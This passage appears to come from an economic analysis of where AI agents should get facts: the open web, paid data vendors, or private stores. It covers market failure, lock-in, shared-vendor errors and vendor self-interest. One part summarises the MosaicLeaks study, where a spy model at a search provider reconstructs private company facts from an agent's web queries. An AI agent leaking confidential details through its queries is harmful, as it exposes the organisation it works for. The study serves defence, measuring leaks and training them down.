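The vendor's rate of false returns is the hardest number for a buyer to check. At $1,000 per wrong answer, the vendor is cheaper than the open web only if that rate is below 0.56%. The buyer would have to check about 6,000 results by hand to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.56% with reasonable confidence.

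*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this kind of uncertainty can destroy a market. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale is p/2. A buyer values that average car at ¾p, which is less than the price, so nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

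Similarly, a data vendor that pays people to check its records can't charge more than a careless rival if buyers can't tell them apart. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies. A guarantee, R in the formula, moves the risk to the seller. Suppose a vendor agrees to pay half the loss from each wrong answer it causes. At $1,000 per wrong answer, a vendor with a 0.4% rate of false returns would expect to pay this firm $10,000 a year, and one with a 1% rate $25,000. The promise costs the careful vendor less, so a vendor's willingness to make it is evidence of good data.

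Brand names are a less reliable sign of quality for data than for cars. The owner of a bad car finds out and can avoid the brand next time, but a firm may never learn that a search result was false.

### Depending on one supplier

A firm that has found a good vendor may have trouble leaving it. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), explains that a buyer with many bidders before a contract can have very few afterwards, once it has invested in things that work only with the winner. Suppose ten vendors offer similar data for $20,000 a year, and the firm spends $10,000 adapting its software to the one it picks. If switching to another vendor would also cost $10,000, the current one can charge almost $30,000 at renewal, and leaving still wouldn't save the firm money in the first year.

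Microsoft's customers had a similar problem in 2025, when the company announced on May 12 that it would shut down its Bing search service for developers on August 11. PPC Land (2025) reported that the replacement cost 40% to 483% more. The replacement also works only as an add-on to certain Microsoft products, so some developers had three months to move to those products or find another search provider. Larger customers such as DuckDuckGo were reportedly unaffected (Thurrott, *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*, 2025). For a customer making 10,000 queries a year, the higher price would have mattered less than the cost of rebuilding the software.

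Williamson's rule is to buy generic goods on the market and to bring work in-house as it depends more on investments specific to one supplier. By 2006, economists had run more than 800 tests of the theory, and the results broadly supported it. Ordinary web search is close to generic, but a collection of records organised around one firm's cases is not. Williamson also notes that buyers can redesign a product to make it less specific, at some loss of performance. A firm could do this by requiring records in a standard format that other vendors use.

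Bringing the work in-house has a drawback too. In Williamson's account, employees have weaker incentives than an outside supplier that keeps its own profits. A private store may stay neglected for years because nobody else is competing to run it.

### One error, many customers

A vendor's mistake can reach all its customers at once. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), found that Equifax, which sells credit scores to lenders, had put test code into its live system on March 17, 2022. Some scores then depended on a fixed date instead of the current one. Before the error ended on April 8, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low. Lenders may have offered thousands of them worse terms.

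Equifax paid a $15 million penalty for this and other failings. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax fined $15 million over its handling of consumer disputes* reports that the money was to go to the regulator's victims relief fund. A lender that bought wrong scores therefore couldn't count on it as compensation.

The formula misses this risk because it adds up one firm's average costs. Suppose 100 firms each have a 0.4% chance of holding a false version of the same recall notice. The chance that all 100 are wrong is practically zero if they run separate stores and err independently, but 0.4% if they share a vendor. The average number of wrong firms is the same in both cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring system can look best for each user yet leave society worse off, because the users all fail together.

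Sharing a vendor also makes errors easier to find and fix, since more customers are looking at the same records and one correction fixes them for everyone. With 100 private stores, each owner has to find and correct the same error separately.

### Vendors with their own interests

A vendor may favour results that benefit it. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that the most visible sources in Baidu's Chinese-language AI answers were mainly Baidu's own sites. Those pages may be accurate and useful, and a company that owns popular sites will naturally cite them often. But the formula leaves out this kind of favouritism, because accurate pages chosen to suit the vendor don't count as false returns. A buyer could check for it by asking a rival vendor the same questions and comparing the sources.

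Vendors can also learn from what customers ask. In 2013, Bloomberg admitted that its reporters could see when clients logged in to their terminals, what they asked the help desk, and how often they used particular functions. The reporters couldn't see trades. CNNMoney reports that Goldman Sachs complained after a reporter mentioned one of its executives' login habits, and that the practice went back to the 1990s.

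An agent's web searches can reveal private information. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which require both private company documents and public web pages. A second model, playing a spy at the search provider, saw only the agent's web queries. In one example, an agent searched twice for the 2020 traffic growth of the retailer Lee's Market, then searched for something else involving the figure 15%. The spy could infer that the retailer's online traffic had grown by 15%, although no single query stated this.

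When the agent was the small model Qwen3-4B, the spy recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Telling agents to protect privacy had inconsistent effects across models, and training an agent only to answer correctly made leaks worse. When Gurung and colleagues also penalised leaks during training, the rate fell to 6.5% and accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. They designed the tasks so that web searches depended on private facts, so ordinary work probably leaks less.

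Contractual protection varies even among one vendor's products, so a buyer has to check the terms of the particular product. Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools* warns developers that neither the compliance promises of its Azure cloud service nor its usual data protection agreement covers queries sent to Bing. For customers of Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product, new terms from early 2026 rule out using such queries for advertising profiles or to improve Bing, according to itelio's *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data*.

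The risk of a leak can more than double the cost of using the vendor. Suppose the firm would lose $5 million if a competitor discovered a takeover plan, and outside searches raise the chance of this by one percentage point a year. That adds $50,000 to the expected yearly cost of using the vendor. If each wrong answer costs $1,000, the total would be $94,000 a year, almost as much as the private store.

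### Who each option suits

The open web suits people who ask about many subjects and lose little when an answer is wrong, such as a traveller looking for lunch. It also suits a journalist who uses an agent to find leads and confirms each one before publishing. The open web costs almost nothing, has the newest information, and includes accurate pages that nobody would have thought to put in a private store.

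A vendor is the better choice for a small firm whose errors are moderately expensive and spread over many subjects, such as a used-car dealer that needs recall notices for hundreds of models. If 100 dealers each hired someone to check the same notices, 99 would pay for duplicate work. The case for a vendor is strongest when the data are official records, the vendor can prove that a search left none out, and the contract includes compensation.

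A private store makes sense for an organisation that works on a narrow subject, asks confidential questions and faces serious consequences from errors. For example, it would suit a hospital pharmacy that needs reliable doses for a few hundred drugs, provided the pharmacy employs someone to keep the doses current. Staff can correct a wrong dose the same day without waiting for a vendor. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, Schneier writes that people who control their own store can decide which old records still matter. His proposed stores would work with many models, which would also make it easier to change AI companies.

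### A private store for critical facts

Most organisations have both critical and trivial questions, so they may do better by sending the critical ones to a private store and the rest to the open web. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10,000 for 2,000 of the firm's queries and $100 for the other 8,000. With the earlier inputs, using the vendor for everything costs $65,600, and using the private store for everything costs $100,400. The combination costs $21,600 in errors and gaps, excluding the store itself, so it is cheaper than the vendor if the firm can run a smaller store for less than $44,000 a year. That seems plausible, since the store would cover far fewer subjects than the $60,000 one.

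The savings depend on sorting the queries correctly. A fixed rule, such as sending every question about a drug dose to the store, is safer than leaving the choice to the agent. If the store has no record, the agent should say so instead of searching the web, where false returns are ten times as common in this example. The agent can still search the web for news or a restaurant near the office.

Microsoft 365 Copilot already combines company files with web search. According to Microsoft, it answers from approved company content, and when web information would help, it sends Bing a query of a few words with the user's and company's identifiers removed. Users can see the exact words it sent. Removing identifiers doesn't help much when the query contains a revealing detail, as in the Lee's Market example.

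Another compromise is to let a vendor search only sites the customer has chosen. Microsoft charges the same $14 per 1,000 for this. The used-car dealer could limit its agent to the recall agency and the carmakers, which would exclude invented contests and planted Reddit comments. The dealer still couldn't correct an error on one of those sites or keep a dated copy of the page.

### Two independent suppliers

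A firm can also buy from two vendors and have the agent answer only when they agree. Let c be the share of one vendor's false returns that the other repeats. The rate of undetected false returns falls from r to c·r, while the vendors' other errors cause disagreements, which add 2(1 − c)r to the gaps. If each vendor charges $20,000 and a wrong answer costs $10,000, the yearly costs are:

| Share of false returns in common (c) | Yearly cost with two vendors |
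|---|---|
| 10% | $65,440 |
| 50% | $144,800 |
| 90% | $224,160 |

One vendor alone costs $224,000, and the private store costs $140,000. Using two vendors costs much less than either option if their errors are mostly separate, but adding a second vendor that repeats nearly all of the first one's errors wastes money.

The evidence on how much vendors' errors overlap is indirect. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), four AI search engines together returned an average of 43 different pages for each of ten prompts, and no engine found half of them. This suggests that a second vendor brings in new pages. But *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that several AI systems relied on the same few sites for niche subjects. Two vendors may therefore be least independent on niche subjects, where false pages have the least competition.

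Vendors that use language models to choose or summarise pages may also share the models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than one third of the time. Still, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike, so paying for two of the best models may add less protection than a buyer expects.

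*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence about search, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Different suppliers can also repeat the same bad source. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) recounts that on April 7, 2025, a small account on X posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. CNBC showed the claim in a banner, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. Stock values swung by $2.4 trillion within ten minutes. A trading agent that compared Reuters with CNBC would have found that they agreed. To catch the error, it would have had to trace both reports to their source or wait for the White House to deny the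 story.
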